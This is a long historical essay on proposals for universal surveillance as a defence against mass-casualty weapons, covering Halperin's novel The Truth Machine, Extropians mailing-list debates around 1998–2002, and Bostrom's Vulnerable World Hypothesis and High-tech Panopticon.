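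Blenkinsop took the idea of monitoring from Brin but wanted it for a different reason. Brin was mainly worried about people who already have power, such as officials and executives, who hold known positions, so the public knows whom to watch. Blenkinsop was worried about weapons that anyone could make from a design and common materials. With such weapons, a student could be as dangerous as a general, and nobody could tell in advance which student to watch.

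Monitoring to prevent such weapons has to cover more places and miss less than Brin's. Brin could leave homes private because the abuses he cared about mostly happen in dealings with other people, but Blenkinsop's monitoring had to cover homes, where he expected somebody to build the bomb. Brin's cameras would be useful even if they caught only some abuses, because exposure discourages other officials and a country can recover from a corrupt minister, whereas a system meant to prevent plagues would fail if it missed one person making them.

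Monitoring for weapons also does not need to be mutual. Brin's proposal works only if citizens can watch the police, but secret police could find a basement bomb without letting anyone watch them. Openness might even increase the danger, because a public picture of somebody building a weapon would show others how to do it. Blenkinsop kept the audits public because he trusted neighbours more than machines, but others could easily accept his reasons for monitoring without making the audits public.

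### *The Truth Machine*

James Halperin, a rare-coin dealer from Dallas, had a different solution to Ware's problem of telling weapons work from lawful work. In his 1996 novel *The Truth Machine*, a young genius perfects an infallible lie detector. Reason's *A Truth Machine* reports that Halperin set the invention in 2024, after a neuroscientist friend guessed it would take 50 years, if it ever happened.

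The novel had a following among the Extropians. In a message titled *The Truth Machine*, More (1996) called Halperin an extropian and highly recommended the book. In September 1998, *Truth Machine Email List* (Hara Ra, 1998) announced a list for people who wanted to start developing a real truth machine.

In the novel, terrorists travel the world with biological weapons and suitcase-sized nuclear bombs. According to Dallas Observer's *Nothing But The Truth*, one of these bombs destroys several blocks of Belgrade in 2002 and causes at least 100,000 casualties. The public is so desperate that hardly anyone objects to the truth machine. Courts adopt it first. Portable models then spread to politics, immigration and job interviews, and eventually people wear them on their wrists. Crime falls, and nations form a world government. Attempting to defeat the machine carries the death penalty. Publishers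 Weekly's *Truth Machine* (1996) called the consequences "well worked out" but the ease of reaching this near-utopia hard to believe.

Cameras cannot show whether a chemist means to cure people or poison them, but a reliable lie detector could check her answer when somebody asked. The detector might also require less surveillance, since a short yearly interview would reveal far less about her than a camera in her laboratory. But a yearly test would miss anyone who decided to build a weapon the week after passing it, which is a reason to make people wear the detector all the time.

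Halperin also needed the machine to be infallible. If a real machine wrongly failed one innocent person in a thousand, testing everyone alive in 1997 would have produced 5.9 million false accusations, a thousand for each of the 5,900 people in Bostrom's calculation.

Readers who wrote to Halperin's website raised other problems. One pointed out that somebody in power would run the machine. Another asked how anyone could know that the scientists who certified it were telling the truth, since nobody could use the machine to check. In Halperin's plot, the inventor secretly programs the machine to ignore his lies, which supports the first reader's point.

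In July 1998 Scott Badger told the Extropians about Halperin's argument that increasingly destructive weapons would practically force society to find some way of identifying dangerous people. Grant replied, "So what?" and wrote that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction and people would have to deal with it. Tim May had given nearly the same answer about nuclear blackmail four years earlier, and neither explained how anyone would deal with a weapon that left no survivors.

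In December 1998 Hanson predicted that truth machines would make honest people avoid intellectuals and cynics, who might talk them out of beliefs they needed to hold sincerely. He feared that this could lead to a bloody suppression of critics. Yudkowsky had hoped in 1997 that a lie detector would keep rulers honest, but by September 1999 he was much more doubtful. He put truth machines in the same category of threat as nanotechnology, because they would give every authority more power over the people under it. He thought they might help voters control politicians in a Western democracy, but only if voters could interrogate the politicians, and he did not expect Congress to make that easy.

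Around the end of 1997, Bostrom asked the list to imagine a narrower device, a machine that could scan a person's mind and find out whether they had committed a particular crime, without revealing anything else. He asked what legitimate reason anyone could have for refusing the scan. Mike Lorrey cited the Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves. Finney gave this as an example of a knee-jerk reaction, and Lorrey's answer does assume the right that Bostrom was questioning. A better answer is that the government decides what counts as a crime, so even a scanner that revealed nothing else could help enforce an unjust law, such as one against helping fugitive slaves.

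The scanner would also come too late for the weapons in Bostrom's thread of August 1997, because a plague that killed everyone would leave nobody to scan the person who released it. To prevent the attack, the police would have to ask people about their intentions, but many more people have violent thoughts than act on them.

### Finney on perfect law enforcement

Finney compared these proposals in August 1998 on the cryptography mailing list that Perry Metzger moderated, after Dianelos Georgoudis had shocked some of its readers by defending financial surveillance. Georgoudis wanted all money to carry a record of its present and past owners. He argued that almost all crime is about money, so traceable money would make theft, tax evasion and drug dealing impossible, and extortion and terrorism much harder. Metzger let Georgoudis's message through to provoke discussion.

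Traceable money would help against a terrorist who had to buy something unusual, but not much against Sandberg's ammonium nitrate, because farmers buy tonnes of it every year. Metzger also doubted that the government could stop criminals from inventing other ways to pay each other. His main objection was political. If a person took a taxi to a café to meet somebody with the wrong beliefs, paying for the fare and the coffee would leave a record of them both. He quoted John Gilmore's warning that once a country has built ideal tools for a dictatorship, a slight change in the government's attitude is enough to produce one.

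Steve Simmons defended tracing for reasons similar to Brin's. He said abuse comes when one group can hide its actions and another cannot, and that traceable payments could end bribery. Matt Curtin replied that Georgoudis wanted to give one authority every power except the power to abuse it, but had not explained how to do that.

Finney saw that the plan for traceable money, like Brin's book and Halperin's novel, offered almost perfect law enforcement within a liberal democracy. He noted that in Halperin's future, only the truth machine stops terrorists from misusing advanced technology. In February he had recognised that people would use encryption, anonymous messages and digital cash to protect their privacy, even if they had to give something up to do so.

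In theory, he wrote, nobody could carry out a coup under such a system, because the plotters would need secrecy in the early stages. This argument holds only if the system also monitors the people who run it. Otherwise they could plan a coup in secret while watching anyone who might resist.

Finney was more worried about the dictatorship of the majority that these technologies might bring. Many laws that people routinely ignore would suddenly become "frighteningly enforceable". Yet he too wanted the rule of law, and he thought that making laws fully enforceable and requiring lawmakers to obey them would be a step in the right direction. He asked how much people would have to give up to achieve this.

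Requiring lawmakers to obey their own laws would get rid of some bad ones. Legislators would soon raise an unreasonable speed limit if every driver who broke it, including them, got a fine. But Texas still made gay sex a crime in 1998, and perfect enforcement of that law would not have inconvenienced most of its legislators. The danger Finney described is greatest for laws that only a minority wants to break.

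Preventing mass murder does not require enforcing every law, so a government could in principle use a truth machine to ask only about weapons. Finney did not discuss that possibility, although Bostrom's scanner had come close to it eight months earlier. The restriction would depend on officials who could add questions whenever they liked.

Metzger replied to Finney by demanding that every American be able to see inside Fort Meade, the National Security Agency's headquarters. Classified documents would also have to vanish, and the CIA would have to open its doors. Then, he wrote, "we can perhaps talk about watching the populace."

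Finney largely agreed. He thought supporters of transparency were "getting a free ride" because the debate compared idealised futures and hardly considered how to reach them. He warned that their arguments might lead to monitoring that never covered the powerful.

That outcome is even more likely when the reason for monitoring is fear of weapons. Brin's argument gives the public a reason to insist on seeing inside Fort Meade, because the purpose of his proposal is to watch officials. Somebody who wants only to stop a plague has no such reason and may have a good reason to keep Fort Meade secret. Some of the classified documents that Metzger wanted made public describe how to build weapons, and publishing them would help the people the monitoring was meant to catch.

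## The spring 2000 debate over universal recording and nanotechnology

Finney had feared monitoring that exempted the powerful. In March 2000, a subscriber to the Extropians list who called himself Zero Powers proposed monitoring the powerful most closely. He also suggested that anyone who wanted a personal assembler should have to accept permanent public recording, so his opponents had to argue about both liberty and weapons.

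### Whether Bill Joy's essay started it

That spring, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in a long *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Judging by the dates, the essay did not set off the Extropians' debate.

The magazine went on sale on Monday 13 March, according to Markoff (2000). That day, in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Smith (2000) was surprised to find no reaction to the essay in the list's archive. Another subscriber replied that someone had mentioned it over the weekend but most members had probably not read it yet.

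By then the list had been arguing for at least five days about "near-anything boxes", meaning assemblers for the home. Zero Powers had compared humanity to five-year-olds who have learned to make sub-machine guns. He was inclined to leave the technology with "Big Brother" until people were mature enough to handle it.

The thread on surveillance began differently, with Daniel Ust asking whether any fascists shared the list's hopes for technology, as Anders Sandberg's reply shows. On 28 March Zero Powers guessed that Mike Lorrey considered him a fascist for favouring gun control and "ubiquitous" transparency.

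Joy's essay may still have made the subject feel more urgent. Pruitt (2000), in *The future doesn't need us*, said the essay had left him glum. He worried that it would become a "marketing slick" for people who wanted more state control. On 6 April Lorrey discussed the fears of Zero Powers and Joy together.

On 8 March, Sandberg had objected to trusting Big Brother. If the public could not be trusted with an assembler, he asked, why trust a government made up of the same people? He restated Bostrom's 1997 arithmetic as the product of the technology's destructiveness, the number of people, and the fraction of them who are dangerous lunatics. He thought it might be possible to limit the population, but very hard to hold back the technology and probably harder still to reduce the fraction of lunatics. He was also not sure that a "transparent society of little brothers" could balance a powerful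 Big Brother. Charlie Stross feared a bureaucracy of loyal, patriotic experts more than a lone maniac, because most maniacs lack the time, money or intelligence to design such a weapon.

### Transparency in proportion to power

By the end of the month, Zero Powers was proposing that the more power people have to meddle in others' lives, the more of their own lives the public should be able to see. The president and members of Congress would live in a "virtual fish bowl". He admitted to a tendency towards "transparency fanaticism", and said that if the decision were his, there would be no secrets at all. He expected that democratic world government would eventually replace national sovereignty and that state secrets would become unnecessary.

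He then added a rule for looking up personal information. If Ann looked up Ben's home address, the system would notify Ben of who she was, what she learned, and when and how she learned it, and would offer him her address. Anyone who wanted files on thousands of strangers would have to give those strangers the same information about themselves.

Dan Fabulich, who became his most persistent critic, noticed that this rule conflicts with the principle. If anyone who examines the president's whole life must open their own life to the president, both end up equally exposed. Fabulich said the result would be total surveillance in Brin's style, with every camera open to everyone. Zero Powers answered, "Yep, that's pretty much the idea," though his scheme went further than Brin's, which had left homes private. In the same message he restored some of the imbalance by letting everybody see a long list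 of facts about officials, including their medical records, credit histories, friends and lovers, without giving up their own privacy in return. The exchange would apply only to information not on the list.

The exchange rule would deter only nosy people who had something to lose. A healthy employer who looked up a job applicant's illnesses would reveal only their own good health in return.

Lorrey thought that exposing leaders would get them killed. Zero Powers replied that Bill Clinton was probably the most watched person on Earth and that his guards had kept him alive. Clinton's public schedule was closely watched, but his guards did not publish their own plans. Lorrey also expected corporations to take over from weakened governments. Zero Powers answered that Microsoft could not legally raise an army and that antitrust law already restrained it.

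Lorrey's more important objection was about computing power. Even if everybody could see the same recordings, he argued, rich and powerful people would learn more from them because they could afford the computing power to sort through them. He called this "structural" secrecy, which would remain even after a government abolished every legal secret. His example was the KGB, which he said had employed one Soviet citizen in five as an informant. That figure is hard to believe, since even the East German Stasi had only about one informer for every ninety people. But a secret police force does not need that many informers to know more than any citizen could.

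Zero Powers compared his system to a search engine. The public would maintain the database, and a slow computer could search it about as well as a fast one. Nobody would need to process all the data, because recording it for retrieval later would be enough.

This is a good answer for someone who already knows what to look for, such as a woman whose bicycle has disappeared, who can ask for the recording of one street on one afternoon. It is not much help to someone who wants to know which of a thousand officials is taking bribes, while an organisation with more computers could search the recordings of all of them.

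### Fabulich's three requirements

Fabulich worked out how much footage people could watch for themselves. If there were one continuous recording per person and everyone watched for six hours a day, nearly as long as he thought they spent watching television, they could cover at most a quarter of the footage. Viewers choosing at random would sometimes pick the same recordings, so between them they would see about 22 per cent. Fabulich expected the share to be much lower because so many would watch celebrities.

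Zero Powers said that a person who saw someone slit a child's throat would not need a computer to recognise a crime. Fabulich asked how that person would know which screen to look at. Zero Powers had already conceded that the system would probably need "strong AI" as well as nanotechnology. Software can now do much of the watching, so the number of hours to watch matters less than in 2000, but whoever has the most computers can still search the most footage.

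Fabulich concluded that transparency is not enough. People need three things:

1. They must be able to see what others are doing.
2. They must be able to recognise wrongdoing when they see it.
3. They must be able to do something about it.

Universal cameras supply only the first. Fabulich imagined a small, well-armed group with the best computers making outrageous demands. Its victims could see exactly how strong it was, and they would know that it could see any attempt to resist. He thought this openness would make the group's threats more believable. Peter Trei had told the cypherpunks much the same a year earlier, but Fabulich also explained why resistance would fail. People who want to remove a despot must arm themselves and organise, and the despot's men would see them doing either.

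Zero Powers replied that despots depend on secrecy, since they always set up a secret police. He said Saddam Hussein would last about two minutes in a transparent society. Fabulich saw no reason why an openly armed police force could not do the secret police's job. Zero Powers answered that if cameras made it so hard to organise against a despot, they would make it just as hard for a despot to organise a seizure of power.

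That works against a conspiracy, but Fabulich pointed out that Hitler had come to power with popular support. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, though they were the largest party when Hitler became chancellor. Fabulich thought an aspiring despot in a democracy would start by picking on minorities. Other people might dislike this but would not fight to stop it, and the cameras would not reveal what he intended to do next.

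Zero Powers answered that becoming a despot in the United States would be unconstitutional. But someone has to enforce a constitution, so his answer assumes that Fabulich's third requirement is already met. Powers had a better reply to the worry that a government could seize the computers holding the recordings. He suggested spreading copies over many machines with no central owner, as Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, did with its messages. This would protect people's ability to see, but they could still be prevented from acting.

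Ust described a case in which people could act but did not want to. In a society that despises gay people, he wrote, a man beats his gay neighbour to death in full view of the cameras. Most viewers change the channel, some enjoy it, and the authorities prosecute half-heartedly. Zero Powers insisted that American law protected everyone and that transparency would guarantee that killers were identified, caught and convicted. Cameras might guarantee that killers are identified, but a conviction also needs a prosecutor and a jury who care about the victim.

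Greg Burch, who admitted he had only skimmed the thread, wondered whether truly universal surveillance was a straw man. *Technological Reform and Liberty* (Finlayson 2000) quotes his suggestion that the list consider smaller steps, such as a "shoulder cam" that recorded police officers only while they were on duty. The list gave far more attention to universal surveillance. Researchers later tested almost exactly what Burch described, with modest results in Washington and elsewhere.

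### An assembler for anyone who agrees to be recorded

On 31 March the argument moved to weapons. Billy Brown wrote that most people would refuse to support any universal system, because very few would accept permanent public cameras in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Zero Powers asked him to suppose that the public could have assemblers, but that anyone who wanted one first had to agree to have every interaction with any other person, computer or "nanodevice" recorded and publicly stored. People could then choose whether to be watched, and Powers asked Brown which he would choose.

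Brown answered within two hours that no free society could offer such a choice. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Assemblers would have several makers. A buyer who disliked one firm's conditions could go to another firm or another country, and no monopoly would last long.
2. A government would therefore have to impose the condition by law. Brown guessed that 99 per cent of voters would want nanotechnology and 99 per cent would oppose compulsory surveillance, so they would approve the machines and reject the recording.
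3. Even if the law passed, some people would sign the agreement and ignore it, others would sell unrecorded machines on a black market, and criminals would never record themselves.
4. Only a police state could enforce the condition, and it would have to control the whole world. That state would then decide who was watched and who did the watching.

Zero Powers replied that nanotechnology would be even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so governments would guard it just as tightly. Powers asked Brown whether he had tried to buy a nuclear weapon lately and, if he couldn't, whether that was because he lived under an authoritarian government.

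This is a fair reply to Brown's last step. Without a world police state, democracies ban private nuclear weapons and most countries have agreed not to build any. Democracies also make people accept recording in return for using dangerous machines. Airliners, for instance, record what the pilots say in the cockpit. But investigators do not normally publish those recordings in full, and the pilots are not recorded at home.

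Lorrey answered yes. Without an authoritarian government, he wrote, he would already have built a nuclear propulsion system and left the planet. He called the claim that nanotechnology was more dangerous than nuclear weapons pure speculation. He also asked what a man who wanted no secrets was hiding behind a pseudonym. The question was unfair, since someone can want everyone to give up secrecy without wanting to go first.

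Brown gave a more useful answer on 4 April, when he compared assemblers with chemical and biological technology. Nuclear weapons have few peaceful uses, so banning them deprives ordinary people of little. Chemical plants can make poison gas, but civilians ran thousands of them because their products were valuable, and governments regulated them mainly for safety. He thought only a series of frightening disasters would persuade the public to accept strict controls. Brown understated the existing controls, because a treaty in force since 1997 allowed international inspectors into many civilian chemical plants. But those inspectors visit factories, whereas Zero Powers wanted to record the whole lives of everyone who owned a useful household machine.

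Self-copying would make the bargain harder to enforce than either man said. Unlike a stolen chemical plant, a stolen assembler might make more assemblers. One owner who evaded the recording could then supply assemblers to everyone else who wanted to evade it.

The public recordings would include the instructions for anything an assembler built, so they could spread weapon designs, as Blenkinsop's public audits might have done. Zero Powers had proposed spreading copies across thousands of computers to stop a government from seizing them, but this would make a weapon design almost impossible to delete. The recordings would also be retrieved too late to stop a plague.

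A narrower bargain would record only what the assembler made and show it only to inspectors. This would avoid most objections to recording in bedrooms, but lose the openness that Zero Powers relied on to keep the inspectors honest. Sandberg had expected only that manufacturers would fit assemblers with locks to stop children from making guns or adults from accidentally ordering sulphuric acid. A determined expert might remove such a lock, as people had removed restrictions on computers.

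Brown himself preferred defence. In mid-March he had suggested artificial immune systems against hostile nanomachines, and an early warning system to detect large-scale manufacturing of larger weapons. The early warning system is also a kind of monitoring, but it would look for armies of robots and could leave most households alone. It would miss weapons small enough to make at home, so Brown was depending on the immune systems against those.

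### Why nobody had done it yet

Brown had asked why terrorists made so little use of existing chemical and biological technology. If almost nobody wanted to kill at random, there would be less need to record everyone.

Adrian Tymes suggested that people who learn enough to build such weapons usually also learn better ways to get what they want. Brown thought this was roughly right but still preferred real defences to guesswork. Zero Powers at first attributed the lack of attacks to fear of retaliation. After Brown pointed out that bombers already risk death, Powers concluded that they must lack access to the technology, since they would otherwise use it. Stross disagreed, citing the Irish republican groups. Jeff Davis argued that terrorists have political aims and choose whatever violence they think will advance them. Burch said a very senior American defence figure had told him that people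 in defence circles found the lack of such attacks somewhat mysterious.

Davis's explanation covers political groups but not someone who wants everyone dead. Aum Shinrikyo was already a serious exception to Tymes's theory, having recruited trained scientists before its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Expertise does not rule out such attackers, though it may make them rarer.

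To find the dangerous few in advance, Lorrey proposed that everyone should have to pass a brain scan on reaching adulthood before using transhumanist technologies, perhaps with a new test every ten years. He believed such scans could easily detect sociopaths and psychopaths. Two years earlier he had cited the Fifth Amendment against Bostrom's imaginary crime scanner. His new proposal was in one way more intrusive, because it would restrict people for what they might do. It also depended on the scan working, and Sandberg had warned that people can be dangerous lunatics without knowing it or showing it to others.

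### Conrad Schneiker's competing insurers

The opponents of universal monitoring mostly assumed that a state would run it. On 29 March Phil Osborn told the list that Conrad Schneiker, whom he recalled meeting in about 1979 at monthly parties held at a libertarian business, had thought otherwise. By Osborn's account, Schneiker argued that a high-tech civilisation could survive only with universal surveillance, because the price of destroying the whole species was falling exponentially.

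Schneiker opposed having one state do the watching, since nobody could guard the guards. He thought only a competitive system could work in the long term, probably with insurance companies looking for dangerous behaviour. This is Osborn's second-hand summary of conversations from about twenty years earlier, and Schneiker may have put it differently. If the date is right, he reached the conclusion several years before Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and about a decade before Brin's *Earth*.

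The proposal resolves part of Brown's objection, because no single authority would choose the watchers. An insurer that might have to pay for a factory explosion has good reason to inspect the factory, and a customer bullied by one insurer could switch to another.

Insurance is much less suited to extinction. An insurer pays claims after a disaster, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to file a claim or pay it. An insurer would lose no more from a plague that killed everyone than from a smaller disaster that bankrupted it, so the extra deaths would not affect its premiums. Competition could also reduce safety, since many customers would prefer the insurer that watched them least. A would-be mass murderer would not buy insurance unless somebody forced him to. The insurers could refuse to deal with anyone uninsured, but if they all did so together, they would start to resemble the single authority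 that Schneiker wanted to avoid.

### Spike66 and Eugen Leitl, December 2002

The question came up again on Christmas Eve 2002, after the September 2001 attacks had made mass murder by terrorists much easier to imagine. A member who wrote as spike66 said that every society would have a few people who fantasized about killing as many others as possible, and that technology would let individuals do more and more damage. He wrote that "terrorists take away our right to privacy" and said he had been convinced since 1995 that universal surveillance would come whatever path the future took.

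Eugen Leitl replied the next morning that this did not follow. He said people could fantasise as much as they liked, so long as they could not act on it. He counted only explosives, nuclear weapons, nerve agents and biological agents as truly destructive technologies, and set aside the fear that self-copying machines would eat the living world. He considered blanket surveillance one of the worst ways to prevent casualties, especially when an automated device could deliver a tiny package that killed people over a large area.

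He proposed three defences instead. People should spread out, so that no single attack could reach many of them. Sensors everywhere should detect dangerous agents as they appeared and warn anyone nearby. Physical barriers, from gloves and masks to sealed habitats that recycle their own air and water, should keep the agents out. To make spreading out bearable, he wanted money for fast networks outside the cities and for "telepresence", which would let people meet as convincing images. He expected the threats to fall almost to zero once people lived this way.

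Distance protects people well from a bomb or a cloud of nerve gas. It is less reliable against an infection that spreads before anyone feels ill, though people who meet through screens would catch fewer infections, and sensors might detect the germ sooner. Leitl's sensors would be much less intrusive than spike66's surveillance, because they would test the air for a germ without needing to record who was breathing it.

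Leitl argued that surveillance would be a poor defence, while spike66 had predicted that people would adopt it, so they were partly answering different questions. A frightened public could adopt surveillance even if Leitl was right, particularly as governments can put up cameras much faster than they can empty cities.

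## Nick Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

In August 1997 Nick Bostrom asked the Extropians for a better defence against weapons of mass destruction than a world government. Over the next two decades he often proposed surveillance as part of the defence, and in 2019 he described a system that would record nearly everyone nearly all the time. His earlier texts were much closer to David Brin's position. In 2000 and 2002 he wanted the public to be able to watch the watchers, but by 2019 he relied on a different safeguard.

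### A broadcast from 2050

*The World in 2050* (Bostrom, 2000) is a dialogue in the form of a BBC virtual-reality programme dated 14 August 2050. Bostrom wrote it in the same year that Zero Powers offered the Extropians assemblers in exchange for permanent recording. In the story, attackers killed millions of people with engineered viruses in the 2010s and 2020s. By 2050, nobody has built a working defence against self-copying nanomachines, so a few powers keep assemblers to themselves and a global surveillance network looks for anyone else trying to build them.

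Chun, a technology editor, believes the network is probably the reason humanity is still alive. He explains that much of it already existed, because companies watched their customers, police watched public places and armies watched foreign countries. Cheap cameras the size of gnats and face-recognition software then joined these systems. Politicians accepted the need for controls partly because they had learned to trust betting markets on future events, an idea Bostrom took from Robin Hanson.

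Anyone in this world can find out what anyone else does. Emily, who runs the technology company Cisco, compares it to a nudist colony, where people soon stop being embarrassed. She thinks people have become more tolerant because they can see that everyone has similar vices. Chun insists that the network must be "transparent in both directions" so that citizens can watch the government too. Brin made both arguments, although neither character names him.

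The third guest, a philosopher called Neil, is less confident. He fears that somebody will find a way to trick the network, and says that intelligence agencies are discussing whether to monitor research on counter-surveillance as well. But he asks how anyone could know which research might lead to such a trick. This would be a problem for any system that must never fail, because it has to watch for new ways to evade it as well as for new weapons.

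Like public home audits, the network could also let a terrorist learn to build an assembler by watching the laboratories that have one. If the authorities closed those laboratories to public view, the network would no longer be fully transparent in both directions.

Bostrom warned readers not to put much weight on the dates, and a character in a dialogue does not necessarily speak for its author. But two years later he endorsed two-way transparency himself.

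### Brin in a footnote

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He expected a destructive self-copying machine to be considerably easier to develop than an active shield against it. Until the shield was ready, governments would have to keep assemblers away from anyone who might misuse them.

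Bostrom imagined that one laboratory had just built the first assembler and that others would soon follow. He argued that governments should then restrict how people could use assemblers and set up "a thorough monitoring program". If a country refused to take part, the others should try persuasion, then pressure, and finally force, even if it had attacked nobody. He suggested that they might compensate its people afterwards. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", because it would make such rules easier to enforce.

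Bostrom's clearest endorsement of Brin is in a footnote to that recommendation. He admitted that dictators could use surveillance and wrote that it seemed important to aim for Brin's "two-way transparency", in which everyone can watch the agencies that watch them.

The same paper suggests that surveillance, which could prevent one existential disaster, could also cause another. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist movement taking over the world and using advanced surveillance to make revolt impossible. If the movement then stopped all progress for good, that would be an existential disaster by his definition, even if nobody died. He thought permanent stagnation of this kind was much less likely than extinction, but he gave a substantial probability to a group of scenarios that included a repressive world government with more advanced technology.

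Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher whom Bostrom had thanked for comments on that paper, argued in a 2006 essay that records deter ordinary criminals, who do not want to be caught, but not terrorists who accept capture or death. Recordings that police check afterwards may therefore be enough to prevent burglaries, but stopping a suicidal attacker requires somebody to be watching while the attack is being prepared.

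Bostrom cited Brin again in 2009, in *The Future of Humanity*, but only when predicting that surveillance and data-mining would make it possible to track events in the physical world to an unprecedented extent. He referred to *The Transparent Society* but did not mention mutual transparency. Later on the same page he discussed what he called a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the top. He wrote that surveillance might make a singleton immune to revolt, and that it would have no outside competitor to force it to change.

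### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom's fullest treatment of the subject is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in November 2019. Drafts had circulated for at least a year, and a Chinese translation of one, *弱势世界假设*, dates from 2018.

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black one, which he attributed to luck rather than care.

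To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, the materials for a nuclear bomb are very difficult to produce, but nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Szilard would have had to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In what Bostrom called the optimistic version, bombs destroy many cities, survivors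 live without glass or electricity, and police make frequent raids and execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials.

He then stated the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity (then more than 1.1 billion people) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

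The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. **Limited global governance.** Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
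3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom called those few the "apocalyptic residual".

A weapon can be harder to make than the glass bomb and still be a black ball if each use does more damage. Bostrom imagined a weapon that five people with some skill could make in a year. If it was a single bulky nuclear bomb, more terrorist groups could destroy a city, but most cities would probably survive. He thought civilisation would probably last only a few years if the team could instead make a germ capable of killing billions after a single release.

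Bostrom considered it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

Two of Bostrom's old correspondents from the Extropians list were doubtful about the evidence so far. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's draft, Hanson (2018) feared that existing governance does especially badly with extreme scenarios, citing the policy world's response to nanotechnology. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared the killing power of weapons through history and found that it rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg also found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about equal killing power per dollar, that heavier weapons required large support teams, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

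Sandberg's finding is a good reason not to assume that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous. It is weaker evidence on whether a black ball exists, because in Bostrom's example the danger comes from a single discovery, which no one could predict from a graph of earlier weapons.

### Why punishment is not enough

Bostrom again assumed, as in his 1997 arithmetic, that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon. Threats of punishment do not affect these people. He wrote that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would fail even if every attacker were certain to be caught. He concluded that the state must stop the act before it happens, which he called preventive policing.

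In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer objected that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, societies might do better to reduce their number further, for instance by treating mental illness or preventing radicalisation. Bostrom had considered this and thought halving the number of such people (the "apocalyptic residual") would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

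That figure looks surprisingly small, but one can roughly reconstruct it. Bostrom supposed that if one person could kill at least a million people, then a death toll of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive might be about equally likely. The range from a million to 7.6 billion, the world population in 2018, spans about 3.9 factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the weapon is powerful enough for the original number to devastate civilisation but not for half that number. Such weapons fall within a factor of two in destructive power, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten. Since 0.3 divided by 3.9 is about 0.08, halving the number of attackers would lower the probability of devastation by about eight percentage points.

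The calculation depends on that spread of possibilities, which is a guess. Reducing the residual would help more if people were more likely to invent weapons that need hundreds of attackers than weapons that need only one. Halving the residual might even remove the danger completely if it contained only one or two people. Bostrom's more basic point is that when a single attacker is enough, the residual has to fall to zero.

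He also rejected several general solutions. He thought stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and extremely harmful. Censorship couldn't prevent others from rediscovering dangerous ideas independently, and controlling materials would work only if they were uncommon. He favoured delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but did not expect this to solve the problem if attacking were permanently easier than defending.

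Domestic surveillance would not stop two countries from launching nuclear attacks if each had a strong incentive to strike first. Bostrom thought it might even make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars had depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. He therefore wanted effective global governance, which could deal with conflicts between states and also make every country monitor its citizens. If a single plague could kill billions, he wrote, a country that refused to set up the necessary monitoring, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would resemble a failed state that harbours terrorists.

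### From the tag to the arrest

Bostrom called his illustration the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. The system would work as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras facing in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.
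2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
3. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
4. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or request a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.
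6. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may arrest them or the authorities may impose another penalty.

Software would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Other software and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways the system could be used.

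This system would satisfy Freitas's distinction, because it could catch a terrorist while still preparing an attack. It would also go much further than Brin's second city, where homes stay private.

False alarms may be less of an obstacle than they first appear. Suppose the software wrongly flags one waking hour in every million. With 7.6 billion people awake for 16 hours a day, it would raise about 120,000 false alarms daily. If each took five minutes to check, fewer than 1,300 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all. Even if the software raised a thousand times as many false alarms, the system would need only about 1.3 million officers on duty each day, or one for every 6,000 people.

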